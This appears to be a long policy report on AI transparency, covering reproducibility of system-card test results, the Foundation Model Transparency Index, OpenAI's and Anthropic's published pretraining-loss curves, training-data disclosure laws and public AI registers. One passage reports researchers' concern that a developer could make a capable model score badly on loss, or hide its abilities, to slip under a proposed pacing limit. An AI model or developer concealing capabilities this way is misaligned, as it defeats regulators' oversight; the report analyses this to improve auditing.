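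### Who has gained so far

Watchdogs have gained most visibly from the published frameworks, because they can hold a company to its promises. Developers that had already published such documents voluntarily also benefit, since their large competitors now must do the same. That may help explain why Anthropic supported the bill while several industry groups opposed it. Customers and the wider public benefit only if this pressure makes companies more careful, and there is no good evidence yet on whether it has.

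It is harder to identify anyone who has gained from the private reports. OES may have learned useful things from the internal-use summaries, but the confidentiality rules prevent outsiders from finding out. The most certain beneficiaries are the developers, which can tell the state about a risk without informing competitors, journalists or people who might sue them. That protection could be justified if it made companies more willing to be frank and officials acted on what they learned.

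The Hugging Face disclosures, which no transparency law required, have helped more people than any report the state is known to have received. Anthropic found faults in its own testing, researchers obtained evidence about how agents behave, legislators discovered a gap in their law, and litigants also benefited. But these benefits depended on the victim noticing the attack and announcing it. The first OES summary should at least show whether developers have reported any critical safety incidents that the public does not already know about.

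## Published test results and training data summaries

The public learns about failures such as the Hugging Face hack only irregularly, but developers publish test results with almost every important model. Most of these results appear in system cards, which companies issued voluntarily before SB 53 required large frontier developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments. Readers can learn a lot from a system card, but they usually can't check its results themselves.

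### What it takes to check a score

A system card typically covers tests of the model's capabilities, such as solving mathematics problems or writing software, and tests of risk, such as whether the model helps people make weapons. It may also describe the model's safeguards and name outside organisations that tested the model before release. Many of the tests are benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks for comparing models.

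To check a result, an outsider needs to know:

- the method, including which part of a benchmark the developer used and how it marked the answers
- the exact version of the model, since several versions may share a name
- the prompts (the instructions the model received), along with any tools and settings
- how many attempts the model had at each question, and how often the developer ran the whole test
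- which results the developer left out.

The number of attempts a model gets can greatly change its score. Suppose a model solves a type of problem 30% of the time. If it gets ten independent attempts and needs only one success, its chance of passing is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%. The 30% figure is the relevant one for a customer who plans to run the model once, but the 97% figure may matter more to a safety researcher who wants to know whether a persistent attacker could get dangerous instructions out of the model.

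Test labels can also mislead. *EVALUATION CARDS* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) traces the claim that GPT-5 scored 0.994 on MATH, a family of mathematics tests. The score, as reported by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, is for the advanced questions in MATH-500, one test in that family. Readers would learn very little by comparing it with another model's score on a different part of MATH.

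Reuel and colleagues built a tool that gathers such details in one place and applied it to about 102,000 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. In 96.5% of cases, at least one of the basic settings needed to repeat the test was missing. Where a developer and an outside organisation had both reported results, the outside organisations supplied 16.6% of these settings and the developers supplied none.

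These figures probably make developers look somewhat worse than they are. The tool draws on a community collection of results, so a setting may be missing because nobody copied it over. Outside testers also often use standard software that records settings automatically. This suggests that developers could easily improve their reporting by publishing the same kind of record when they announce a score.

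Checking test results matters because they often differ between organisations. In the study, 98.2% of the pairs of models and benchmarks had a result from only one organisation. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold in just over half of cases. These differences don't show who was right, and some may come from legitimate differences in method. But without the test settings, readers can't tell whether a difference in method is legitimate or just makes a model look better.

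Omitted results are the hardest to detect. If a developer tries five sets of prompts and reports only the best one, readers can't tell that it tried the other four. Rules for drug trials limit this problem by requiring sponsors to register a trial before it starts, but developers normally publish a system card after testing is over. Reuel and colleagues found that developers also differ in which tests they report, so a missing benchmark may mean that the developer scored badly on it or never ran it.

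### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), by a group of mostly university researchers, is the broadest comparison of what developers publish. A foundation model is a general-purpose model that people can adapt to many uses. The index scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, giving one point for each piece of information a company adequately disclosed. The indicators cover the inputs to the model, such as training data and computing power, the model itself, and how people use it after release.

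The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40.69 in 2025, but only nine indicators stayed the same. Of the rest, 55 were new and 36 were altered, split or merged versions of old ones. Some also became stricter. In 2024 a company could earn a point for clearly describing several things its model could do, while in 2025 it had to list the abilities it had specifically trained the model to have.

The set of companies and the method of collecting information also changed. All 14 companies in the 2024 index wrote reports about themselves. In 2025 only seven did, and the researchers searched for public information about the other six, including Mistral, whose score fell by 37 points. The drop in the average is therefore poor evidence of how much more secretive the industry became.

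Some companies became more secretive. AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025, even though its total score was among the highest. Meta's score halved, and a failure to take part doesn't explain the drop, because the company wrote its own report in both years.

Companies published many test results, but seldom with enough detail for outsiders to repeat the tests. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the test questions. A model trained on the test questions may score well without being able to solve new problems.

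### Why companies that sell to businesses disclosed more

The three companies with the highest scores all sell mainly to other businesses. The gap was largest on the 34 indicators for training data, computing power and other inputs. IBM satisfied all of them. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI satisfied three or fewer each, and Midjourney and Mistral satisfied none.

One explanation is that business customers demand this information. A bank that builds a service on an AI model may have to answer to its own regulators and could face a copyright claim over what the model produces. Unlike someone with a monthly chatbot subscription, it may also have enough bargaining power to insist on answers.

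But these companies may also differ in other ways. All four business-focused companies in the index wrote their own reports, which tends to raise scores because a company knows things about itself that researchers can't find. The scores can be used to check how much this matters.

| Companies | Mainly sell to businesses | Wrote their own report | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs | Yes | Yes | 78 on average |
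| Amazon | Yes | Yes | Between 26 and 46 |
| Google, Meta, OpenAI | No | Yes | Between 26 and 46 each |
| Anthropic, DeepSeek, Alibaba | No | No | Between 26 and 46 each |
| Mistral, Midjourney, xAI | No | No | 15 on average |

The business-focused companies averaged between 65 and 70, and the other nine averaged about 28 to 30. Writing a report doesn't explain the whole gap, because Google, Meta and OpenAI wrote reports and still scored far below IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs. Having business customers doesn't fully explain it either. Amazon scored no better than the middle group, and Anthropic, which also has many business customers, disclosed almost nothing about its inputs.

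Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group for leading developers, and all five scored in the middle of the index. Wan and colleagues suggest that big companies want to avoid an embarrassing score but have little reason to aim for a high one. The highest-scoring companies may also have less to lose by disclosing their training methods, since competitors would presumably rather copy the methods behind the most capable models.

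The sample may also exaggerate the gap. Ten of the 23 companies the researchers approached do not appear in the index. One declined because it thought this kind of transparency was inappropriate for companies that focus on business customers. Its customers may get what they need under a confidential contract, in which case even strong demand from buyers would not lead to public disclosure.

The index includes only four business-focused companies, too few to settle the question. It would help to ask buyers what information they requested and whether they received it publicly or in private. The index shows that a company can disclose a great deal and stay in business, which weakens the argument that publishing this information is impossible.

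### Who uses the published results

Server logs revealed that hedge funds were among the readers of company filings, but there appear to be no equivalent records for system cards. Businesses have reason to consult test results before choosing a model, and Reuel and colleagues describe this as one of the main uses of such results. But they interviewed only 12 people, including engineers and policy staff, so their study can't show how often buyers read a system card or change their minds because of it.

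Marketing is easier to see, because the developer that reports a score usually also sells the model. A company can choose the benchmarks and settings that favor its model. The results can still be accurate, but a buyer learns more from a test that every developer has to report in the same way, since a company can't quietly drop it after a bad result.

Rankings such as the index can also prompt companies to disclose new information. Companies that appeared in both the 2023 and 2024 editions disclosed new facts in 2024, including some that had never been public. In 2025, companies corrected or added to an average of 18.9 answers after seeing their provisional scores, and the scores rose by an average of almost ten points. The researchers were unusually active intermediaries, since they got companies to disclose facts as well as interpreting what companies had already published.

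This work took a year for the 2025 edition, partly because facts about one company may be scattered across its website, technical papers and reports to regulators. Wan and colleagues tested an AI agent that could help. For the six companies that did not write reports, the agent found information that the human team had missed on an average of 13 indicators per company, and missed information that the team had found on an average of eight. But it retrieved irrelevant material that looked relevant, so an expert had to check everything.

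### OpenAI's pretraining record

In November 2026, OpenAI published its record of pretraining loss going back to GPT-3.5. The disclosure shows in unusual detail what safety researchers and rivals can do with the same figures. Pretraining is the first stage of building a language model, in which the model learns to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection. Loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen before.

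If a model gives the correct next piece of text a probability of *p*, its loss on that piece is −ln *p*. Its overall loss is the average over the whole test. A model that always gave the correct piece a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69, and one that always gave it three quarters would have a loss of 0.29. Researchers often convert loss into perplexity, which is *e* raised to the power of the loss. Lower perplexity is better, and these two models would have perplexities of 2 and 1.33.

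In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposed that developers agree on limits based partly on this measure, and not cross a limit until they had become better at understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. No disclosure law required OpenAI to publish the figures, so the company decided how much to reveal and can stop publishing them at any time.

Two days later, METR used the data to measure how quickly OpenAI's models were improving. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted one straight line to the figures from 2022 to early 2026 and another to those since February 2026. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year in the first period and 0.156 a year in the second, or 7.1 times as fast. This means perplexity fell by about 2% a year in the first period and about 14% a year in the second.

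The second line covers less than a year, so a few models largely determine its slope. OpenAI measured the loss on a small sample of its own computer code. Outsiders can't inspect that code, so they can repeat METR's calculation but not the measurements behind it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that between GPT-4 and GPT-4o OpenAI changed how its models divide text into pieces, and that the figures may not correct for this. Mowshowitz also mentions the philosopher Toby Ord's suspicion that the method of measurement produced the shape of the curve, but thinks this is unlikely.

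Even if the measurements are right, the cause of the change is uncertain. In *gw's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argued that OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for about two years and then fixed the problem. It could then have applied two years of research and a backlog of computing power in a few months. If so, the rapid fall may not last once the backlog is used up. If AI is speeding up the research, the fall could continue or get faster.

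gw called the first explanation the one to beat and criticised METR for leaving it out of its report. That seems a fair criticism, because the timing fits what OpenAI's president had said publicly about the company's research. But it is an inference from outside the company, as gw acknowledges. Loss figures from other developers would help, since a rival without OpenAI's earlier difficulties should not show the same sudden improvement if gw is right.

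### Testing the proposal behind the figures

Safety researchers also used the disclosure to examine whether limits on loss would work. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, supported the idea but preferred other ways of slowing AI development. They are members of the AI Futures Project, a research group that has called for a slowdown.

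One objection from Larsen and colleagues is that a company could cheat by making a capable model score badly. A model that gave the letter Z a probability of zero would have an infinite loss on any text containing a Z, because −ln 0 is infinite, but it could still be very capable. This trick would be easy to spot, but a company might find a subtler one. They therefore want technical auditors to examine the training methods and data, and perhaps to train the model a little further to reveal abilities the company has hidden.

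Publishing a low loss now advertises OpenAI's technical skill. If a limit required the company to stop when loss fell too low, it would have a reason to make its models look worse. Figures that are reasonably trustworthy when disclosed voluntarily may need independent checking once a rule depends on them.

Another objection is that models can improve without any change in pretraining loss, because developers train them further after pretraining. Ivanov tested this with models that anyone can download in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*. Among models with the same loss, scores on a broad capability index rose 52% as fast (plausible range 35% to 75%) as those of the best downloadable models overall.

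If this applies to the leading companies, a limit on loss could at most roughly halve the speed of progress. Ivanov warns that it may not apply to them, especially since a limit would push companies to put more effort into the later stages of training. Still, within only eight days the disclosure had led to an estimate of how well OpenAI's proposal might work, which a confidential report to a regulator would not have allowed.

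### What rivals could learn

Pachocki acknowledged that the figures give competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand". Mowshowitz used them to infer how OpenAI's models had improved. Loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later, except in the larger GPT-4.5, so most of OpenAI's progress in that period must have come from training after pretraining and from reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3 and improved further with an unreleased model.

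Competitors can learn from OpenAI's figures that a large improvement in pretraining is possible, though not how OpenAI achieved it. That could persuade them to spend more on finding one. A drug's failure can have the opposite effect, leading rivals to stop similar projects. In Hirshleifer's terms, such information can create value by directing research to where it will be most productive. But if AI is already advancing too fast for safety work to keep up, as Pachocki's proposal implies, a rival's faster progress could harm the public.

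The disclosure prompted at least one other. On 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), published the company's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and described this as "responding in kind". Drug companies tend to disclose less when their rivals disclose more. Anthropic did the reverse, perhaps because both companies wanted to influence a debate about common limits. Four days before Kaplan's paper, Mowshowitz had also publicly pressed Anthropic to publish its figures.

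Outsiders started studying the new chart within hours. According to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology news outlet 机器之心, the chart shows three unreleased models, from August, September and November 2026. The November model has a much lower loss than its predecessors and scores well above Anthropic's best released model on a measure of general ability. A competitor could use this to guess how strong Anthropic's next product will be.

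However, rivals can't directly compare the two companies' figures. Loss depends on the test text and on how the models divide it into pieces, so a lower number from one company doesn't necessarily mean a better model. The curves are more useful for following each company's progress over time, which is also what safety researchers most want to know.

The same article reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said most of the Claude models released in 2026 each used less than 10²⁶ operations in a single training run, and often far less. SB 53 uses that threshold to define a frontier model, although it also counts computing power used for later training. The disclosure should interest legislators more than competitors, because it means some very capable models may fall outside the law's rules, as Anthropic's Guru had suggested in August.

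### Evidence that only an evaluator saw

Anthropic had been more guarded a month earlier, when METR assessed how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Under their agreement, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR could tell readers about any redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it "could accelerate other AI developers".

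This arrangement has advantages over a system card. An independent organisation examined the evidence and published its main conclusions freely, and readers at least know that something is missing.

But METR also found that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Outsiders could not suggest other interpretations the way gw did with OpenAI's data, so they had to rely on METR's judgement. Even an honest, skilful evaluator can overlook an explanation that occurs to someone else.

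The case also suggests that claims of commercial harm can change quickly. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, who had no inside information, suspected that the redacted evidence included Anthropic's loss figures. If so, Anthropic withheld the figures in early November because they could help rivals, then published them in early December after a rival had published first. A rule requiring all leading developers to publish the same measure on the same day would remove much of the disadvantage of publishing first.

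### What the training data laws require

Training data is among the subjects AI developers disclose least about, and two laws now require them to disclose some information about it. One of them, the EU's AI Act, requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, based on an official template. Providers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

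California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, requires developers of generative AI systems that people in the state can use to publish a "high-level summary" of the datasets used to develop each system. Developers must give the sources or owners of the data, its approximate size, and the purpose it served. They must also state whether it includes copyrighted material or personal information and whether they bought or licensed any of it. Unlike SB 53, AB 2013 has no minimum for computing power or revenue, so it applies to small start-ups too.

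Authors, artists and publishers wanted training data summaries to find out whether developers had used their work, so that they could object, negotiate a licence or sue. Researchers wanted them to study privacy, bias and the overlap between training data and tests. Wan and colleagues report that Anthropic settled one copyright case, *Bartz v. Anthropic*, for $1.5 billion, which shows that evidence about training data can help litigants obtain large sums from developers.

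In a paper subtitled *Three Disclosure Fallacies*, Shen and colleagues argue that data transparency laws tend to fail in three ways. The disclosures a law requires may not serve its purpose, the requirements may not be enforced, and the disclosures may not change what developers do or what the public understands.

The EU template for training data summaries asks large developers to list the top 10% of the internet domains they collected data from, ranked by the amount of content. A developer that collected text from a million domains would name 100,000 of them. A big news publisher could probably find its site on the list, but a novelist with a small website might not, and then could not tell from the summary whether the developer had used the site.

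To find out whether a model was trained on a test's questions, researchers would need to search the training data for them. Even a complete list of the websites in that data would not be enough, because people copy benchmark questions from one site to another. The questions might also be in data that the developer bought or generated, which a summary describes only in general terms.

Weak enforcement is at least as serious a problem. Anyone can test a food's vitamin content in a laboratory, but an outsider has nothing to compare a training data summary with. AB 2013 doesn't set a penalty of its own or name an agency to check the summaries, so a developer risks little by writing a vague one.

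Even an accurate summary may have little effect on ordinary customers who have no better model to switch to. Litigants are better placed to act on one, but mainly when deciding whether to sue, because once a case is under way they can ask the court to order much more detailed disclosure. Summaries therefore help large publishers with lawyers more than individual writers, unless an organisation reads them on the writers' behalf.

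### Challenges and alternatives

xAI, one of the two lowest-scoring companies in the transparency index, sued California over AB 2013 in December 2025. It argued that the law would take its trade secrets without compensation and force it to speak against its will. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continued.

xAI's argument is strongest for detailed information about how a developer chooses and combines its data, since a rival could use it to build a better model. It is weaker for the fact that a dataset contains copyrighted books, which would help the books' owners much more than a competitor. The words "high-level summary" also leave companies considerable room to protect their methods, although this is the same flexibility that makes the summaries less useful to everyone else.

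The United States has no equivalent national law. H.R. 8094, a 2026 House bill on the same subject, has not become law. The first edition of the transparency index, in 2023, influenced an earlier bill in Congress, the Foundation Model Transparency Act, and the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models.

Instead of publishing a longer summary, a developer could meet the needs of rights holders and researchers by giving a third party direct access to the training data. One of the index's indicators is whether any third party has this access. The third party could search the data for a particular book or benchmark question and report whether it was there, without publishing the developer's full list of sources. The novelist would get an answer about the small website, and a rival would learn little about how the developer had assembled the rest.

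## Official registers of AI models and systems

A register usually gives far less detail about an AI system than a system card, but it can cover every system of a certain kind. If filing is compulsory, outsiders can find out which systems exist and who is responsible for them, including systems their owners would not otherwise have publicised.

Most existing registers cover AI that public bodies use. The European Union is preparing one for systems it classes as high-risk, China requires companies to file details of certain algorithms, and researchers have proposed registers of the most powerful models.

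| Register | Who files | What it lists | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government use of AI, as in the Netherlands, the UK and the US | Public bodies | Each system's name, purpose and responsible body, and occasionally its risks | Everyone |
| The EU database of high-risk systems | Providers, and public bodies that use the systems | Systems for sensitive tasks, such as grading students or scoring credit | Everyone, except for entries on policing and migration |
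| China's algorithm filings | Companies whose algorithms generate content or could sway public opinion | The provider, the field of use and a self-assessment | Officials, with a public lookup page |
| Proposed frontier model registers | Developers of the most powerful models | Computing power, training data, test results and security | Mostly officials |

### AI in government

Das and Guha (2026), in *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers*, collected 8,368 records from 16 national and international inventories covering 72 countries. Some systems appear in more than one inventory, so the records describe fewer than 8,368 separate systems. They sorted the information into 23 types and checked which types public bodies were asked to supply for each inventory and how often they did.

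Every inventory names each system and the body responsible for it, and 14 describe what the system does. Very few have fields for the information someone would need to challenge a decision. Only the US inventory has a field for how to appeal. Two have fields for risks (the Netherlands and the US), two for the legal basis (France and the Netherlands) and two for outside evaluations (France and the US).

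Public bodies often leave fields in their registers empty. The US inventory covers 21 of the 23 types of information, but agencies had filled in only 54.9% of its fields on average, and they often left the appeals field blank. Argentina's inventory was complete but had only five fields. The average US entry still had 11 or 12 completed fields, more than twice as many. But if an agency uses AI to help it refuse someone a benefit, that person will seldom learn from any of these registers how to contest the refusal.

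The number of entries is a poor guide to how much AI a government uses. The US inventory had 3,611 records, the Dutch register 1,507 and the British one 133, although Britain made its reporting standard compulsory for central government departments in 2024. The registers also differ in what they include. About 45% of the American entries described systems still in development, while 91% of the Dutch ones described systems in use.

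Das and Guha also compared some national registers with Public Sector Tech Watch, a separate international collection. Norway's register contained 48 of the 65 Norwegian systems in that collection, while the Dutch register contained only nine of the 168 Dutch systems. The real overlap is probably larger, because they accepted a match only when the records clearly described the same system, and two lists may describe one system differently. Even so, neither list should be treated as complete.

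*Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?* (Peljto, Heilmann and Cerrato, 2026) reviews earlier research on Amsterdam and Helsinki, which in 2020 became the first European cities to publish registers. Both registers consisted largely of uncontroversial systems and left out welfare fraud detection and predictive policing, which people have more reason to question.

### Germany's "marketplace"

Germany has no compulsory national register. In January 2025 its federal government launched a voluntary website, the *Marktplatz der KI-Möglichkeiten* (MaKI, "marketplace for AI opportunities"). Its official aims are to give an overview of AI in public administration, help officials exchange experience and encourage them to reuse existing systems.

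Peljto and colleagues audited MaKI and a second website, Plattform Lernende Systeme, which lists 1,305 projects, mostly from research and industry. They took their criteria from the campaign group AlgorithmWatch's 2025 proposal for a national register. They used publicly visible material to judge whether each site met each criterion fully, partly or not at all, and recorded when an outsider could not tell.

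MaKI did reasonably well on basic facts such as a system's purpose and the institution responsible, and visitors can search and export the entries. Its fields for data protection impact assessments, which review the risks to people whose data a system uses, were empty for every system in the audit, with no explanation. Visitors cannot comment on an entry or report a problem with it. The audit found no systems from the federal police or the Federal Criminal Police Office in the register, despite credible reports that German police use AI.

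The audit's totals are less informative than these specific gaps, because the audit gave a missing logo the same weight as a missing assessment of fundamental rights.

Peljto and colleagues conclude that MaKI mainly serves the administration itself. An agency that wants software for sorting letters can find another agency that already has some and ask how well it works. Taxpayers gain if this avoids paying for the same tool twice, but a supplier may lose a sale. Suppliers could also search the entries for potential customers, although the audit offers no evidence that they do. MaKI therefore seems to serve purchasing agencies better than citizens, and its value to suppliers is uncertain. Singapore's inventory seems more promotional. Das and Guha describe it as a portfolio of technology offers, and a single university supplied 46.7% of the entries.

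In May 2026, MaKI listed 115 active systems and 205 others that agencies were planning or phasing out. Under the AlgorithmWatch proposal, a register would list only systems that agencies are using or have used, because these matter most to the public. Other researchers want planned systems included so that citizens can object before an agency commits itself. Citizens would benefit from early listing only if they had somewhere to send their objections, while suppliers would benefit either way.

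### Who reads the registers

There appear to be no published visitor figures or user surveys for the Dutch, British or Amsterdam registers. Peljto and colleagues also found no sign of user surveys or public consultations for either German website.

The number of entries in a register is much easier to find. The Dutch Algorithm Register's *Dashboard* (2026) shows that the number of published descriptions grew 37%, from 1,034 in July 2025 to 1,421 in April 2026. By June 2026, 513 organisations had joined.

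In 2023, when the Dutch register was new, only 9% of the population knew of it, according to the technology news site Computable. The share that had used it must have been smaller. In a September 2025 letter to parliament, published by Officiële Bekendmakingen (2025), the Dutch government said the register was mainly for citizens but increasingly served public authorities, supervisors and researchers. The passage gives no figures for any of these groups.

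Citizens could benefit from a register they have never heard of if someone who helps them uses it. Waag's *Algoritmeregister van de Nederlandse Overheid*, a training resource for people who help others deal with public services, advises them to look up the algorithm that affected a client and read about its safeguards. It does not report how many helpers do this.

The most useful evaluation is a 2024 study by Nieuwenhuizen, which Peljto and colleagues summarise. Dutch supervisors and watchdog groups told Nieuwenhuizen that the register entries were of limited use to them. Only 5% of the entries included an assessment of fundamental rights, and more than half of Dutch municipalities had registered nothing.

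But filling in the form made civil servants consider whether a system was justified, what law allowed it and how they managed its risks. Nieuwenhuizen called registration a "meaningful box-ticking exercise", and research at six Dutch public organisations reached similar conclusions. Disclosure may do some good even if nobody reads it, as when American factories promised to cut pollution before anyone had seen their figures. The best-documented beneficiaries of the Dutch register are therefore the public bodies that file entries. People affected by their decisions also benefit if officials correct or abandon a bad system, but the summary does not report how often that happens.

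### The EU database of high-risk systems

The EU's AI Act will require a provider, usually the company that develops a system, to register most high-risk systems in an EU database before putting them on the market. The Act lists the sensitive purposes covered, including education, recruitment and credit scoring. Each entry includes the provider's identity, the system's purpose and a brief description of the data it uses and how it works. Public bodies must also register their use of such systems.

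Private users have no such duty, which limits how much the database helps the people a system affects. A rejected loan applicant could look up a credit-scoring product but could not learn from the database whether the bank had used it. The database would be more useful to a competitor of the product's maker, which could see the product's purpose and the countries where it is sold, and would not need to know which bank had bought it.

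Under *Article 49, EU AI Act*, systems for policing, migration, asylum and border control go into a closed section that only the European Commission and certain national authorities can read. These entries omit some details that entries for other systems must include, such as the description of the system's data and logic, so even the officials with access learn less from them. Systems that help run critical infrastructure go into national registers instead.

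There is a case for some secrecy. *Transparency towards Stakeholders*, a chapter of a training course on AI and data protection, notes that public authorities often fear people will evade a system, such as a fraud detector, if they know how it works. The chapter also describes the risk that competitors will copy a company's model. The fear of evasion justifies hiding the signals a fraud detector looks for, but it is a much weaker reason for hiding that the detector exists, which a lawyer representing an asylum seeker might need to know.

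Providers can also decide that a system on the sensitive list is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. In 2025 the Commission proposed ending the duty to register these exempted systems, but legislators rejected the proposal. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) keeps the duty but shortens the form. A provider must still write down its reasons before selling the system, and national authorities can ask to see them. Without the register, authorities might not know which companies had exempted themselves, so they could miss those that had done so wrongly.

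The same regulation delays the rules for high-risk AI. Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as credit-scoring software, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The first date matters more for the database, which covers systems used for listed sensitive purposes rather than AI built into products such as lifts or toys.

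The public database was not operating when Peljto and colleagues did their audit in early 2026. Companies now have little reason to fill it before the end of 2027, so it will be some time before anyone can measure who uses it. Until then, people affected by these systems must rely on national registers, most of which cover only the public sector, or ask the organisation that made the decision about them.

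### China's filings

China announced rules in 2021 that required companies to file details of certain algorithms, and it extended the requirement in 2022 and 2023. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) describes the system as it stood in 2024. The requirement applied to algorithms that generate content, and to those with "public opinion properties" or "social mobilization capabilities", meaning they could influence what large numbers of people think or do. Within ten days of launch, the provider had to report its name, the field in which it used the algorithm and the results of a self-assessment.

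McKernon and colleagues say that the register's main purpose is to manage the effect of generative AI on public opinion and prevent social disruption. That purpose is different from helping users judge whether a product is safe. The government therefore benefits most, because it learns who runs an influential service and whom to hold responsible for it.

There is little evidence about who uses the public information. Das and Guha left the Chinese filings out of their comparison because they found a public lookup page but no official release of the underlying data. A lookup page works well for someone who already has a name to check, such as a business that wants to know whether a supplier has filed, but is much less useful to a researcher who wants to count all the filings or see how they have changed. Companies could fill that gap by collecting the entries and selling them in a searchable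 form, as resellers do with American public records.

### The case for a frontier model register

McKernon and colleagues argue that governments know surprisingly little about the most powerful AI models, given how much they know about other risky products. The EU requires companies to register any chemical they make or import in quantities above one tonne a year. The US keeps registers of medical devices, drug factories and products containing nuclear material. But in 2024, governments had to rely mostly on what AI developers chose to tell them.

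One proposal is for each country to keep a register of frontier models. Officials could use it to track what models can do, identify which ones a law covers, and base new rules on evidence. They would also learn about the technology by running the register. Registration would not require a licence or impose safety standards, so a government could introduce it before agreeing on what a safe model is.

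In their example, a developer would have to register a model before releasing it to the public if it met any one of these conditions:

- training used at least 10²⁶ operations
- the training data contained at least 10¹⁴ tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads
- the model uses at least 10¹² active parameters, the adjustable numbers involved in producing each piece of its output
- training used at least 10²³ operations and the model specialises in a dangerous field, or has proved able to make work in one easier. The fields are nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that copies or improves itself.

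Developers would check their entries twice a year. They could group similar models into a family and submit a full new entry only when a model exceeded the rest of the family by a set margin, such as 20% more computing power. For smaller changes, they would report only the new version's name.

The government would enforce the duty by fining developers that failed to register, but the main pressure would come from customers. Businesses could use a model above the thresholds only if it was on the register, and would face fines if they did not check. Banks have a similar duty to verify their customers' identities. This would save the regulator work, but it would pass some of the cost to companies that only use AI and give the compliance industry a new service to sell.

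Some parts of the proposal have held up better than others since 2024. One of Anthropic's founders has indicated that several of the strongest models released in 2026 may have used fewer than 10²⁶ operations. The condition for dangerous fields would probably still cover a model that can break into company networks. But its threshold is a thousand times lower, so it could also cover small developers, and it applies only after someone has demonstrated the dangerous ability.

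A bigger weakness is that developers would not have to register a model until its release. One of the models in the Hugging Face hack was unreleased. McKernon and colleagues accept that a model can do harm before release, but they chose release as the deadline because earlier entries would be less reliable and would create work for models that never reach the public.

Two laws already provide for more limited versions of such a register. The AI Act requires the European Commission to publish a list of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risks", subject to the protection of trade secrets, according to the text reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman.

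New York will register companies instead of models. From January 2027, large frontier developers, defined by the same thresholds as in California, must file a statement with a new office in the state's financial regulator, according to Wiley Rein's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). They must give their addresses, main owners and three contacts, and renew the statement at least every two years. Failing to file can cost $1,000 a day. *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* (Public.Law) requires the office to publish a list of the companies that have filed, without the contacts. The filings will give officials someone to call in an emergency, but safety researchers will learn little from the public list because the companies on it are already well known.

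### What a frontier register could publish

McKernon and colleagues would keep almost everything in their register confidential, and the public could check only whether a particular model was on it. They fear that rivals would copy commercial secrets, that criminals would exploit test results, and that developers would race harder if they could see one another's progress. They also say a private register would be quicker to set up and meet less resistance from the companies.

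These concerns apply to some fields much more than others.

| Field | Value to a regulator | Value to a rival | Value to a safety researcher | Could the public see it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer, model name and version | Knows whom to contact and which rules apply | Almost none after release | Can match incidents and tests to the right model | Yes, without emergency contacts |
| Computing power and amount of data | Can check thresholds and forecast progress | Can estimate costs and efficiency | Can study how abilities grow with resources | As a broad range |
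| Architecture and training methods | Modest, unless specialists investigate | High | High for a few specialists | No |
| Security measures | Can judge how easily someone could steal the model | Low, but high for a thief | Can compare companies' precautions | Only the general standard met |
| Risk test results | Can decide whether to intervene | Can see how far ahead the developer is | Can check the developer's claims | Methods and main results, without dangerous details |
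| Monitoring after release | Can see what would prompt a response | Low | Can spot failures that nobody is looking for | A summary |

Model names and versions are the easiest information to make public. The dispute over Tesla's crash reports shows why it matters to know which version failed, and outsiders who compare test scores also struggle to tell which version was tested. A public identifier for each version would let an incident database, a test report and the register refer to the same model. Developers would already submit the name of every version under the proposal, so publishing the names would add almost no work.

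The case for secrecy is clearest for a model's architecture, but even that may not be completely secret. According to *Transparency towards Stakeholders*, the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to disclose the models' architecture and number of parameters to companies that build products on them. Business customers can therefore receive information that the public cannot. A regulator should ask how many customers already have a piece of information before accepting that its release would be ruinous.

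It is harder to decide whether a register should make risk test results public. Describing exactly how a model helped someone design a weapon could be dangerous, but it is much less dangerous to report that the model failed a certain test, with the number of attempts and the safeguards in place. California already makes large developers publish summaries of their risk assessments, so a wholly confidential register there would give the public less information than the current law does.

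Almost all of this could stay private and still serve the four purposes that McKernon and colleagues set out, because they all concern what officials know and do. If the register is also meant to let outsiders check developers and officials, the public needs at least the names, the test methods and the main results. Tiered access could give researchers more, with the public, vetted researchers and regulators each seeing different amounts of the same information. For example, a vetted researcher could study exact figures for computing power while a rival developer saw only a range.

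## A disclosure rule written for researchers: the EU Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act regulates online platforms and search engines, and its Article 40 lets researchers obtain data from the largest ones to study the harm those services may do to society. People with a commercial interest in the research cannot apply. This excludes the hedge funds, competitors and resellers that use other disclosure rules heavily, but it doesn't ensure that researchers get the data.

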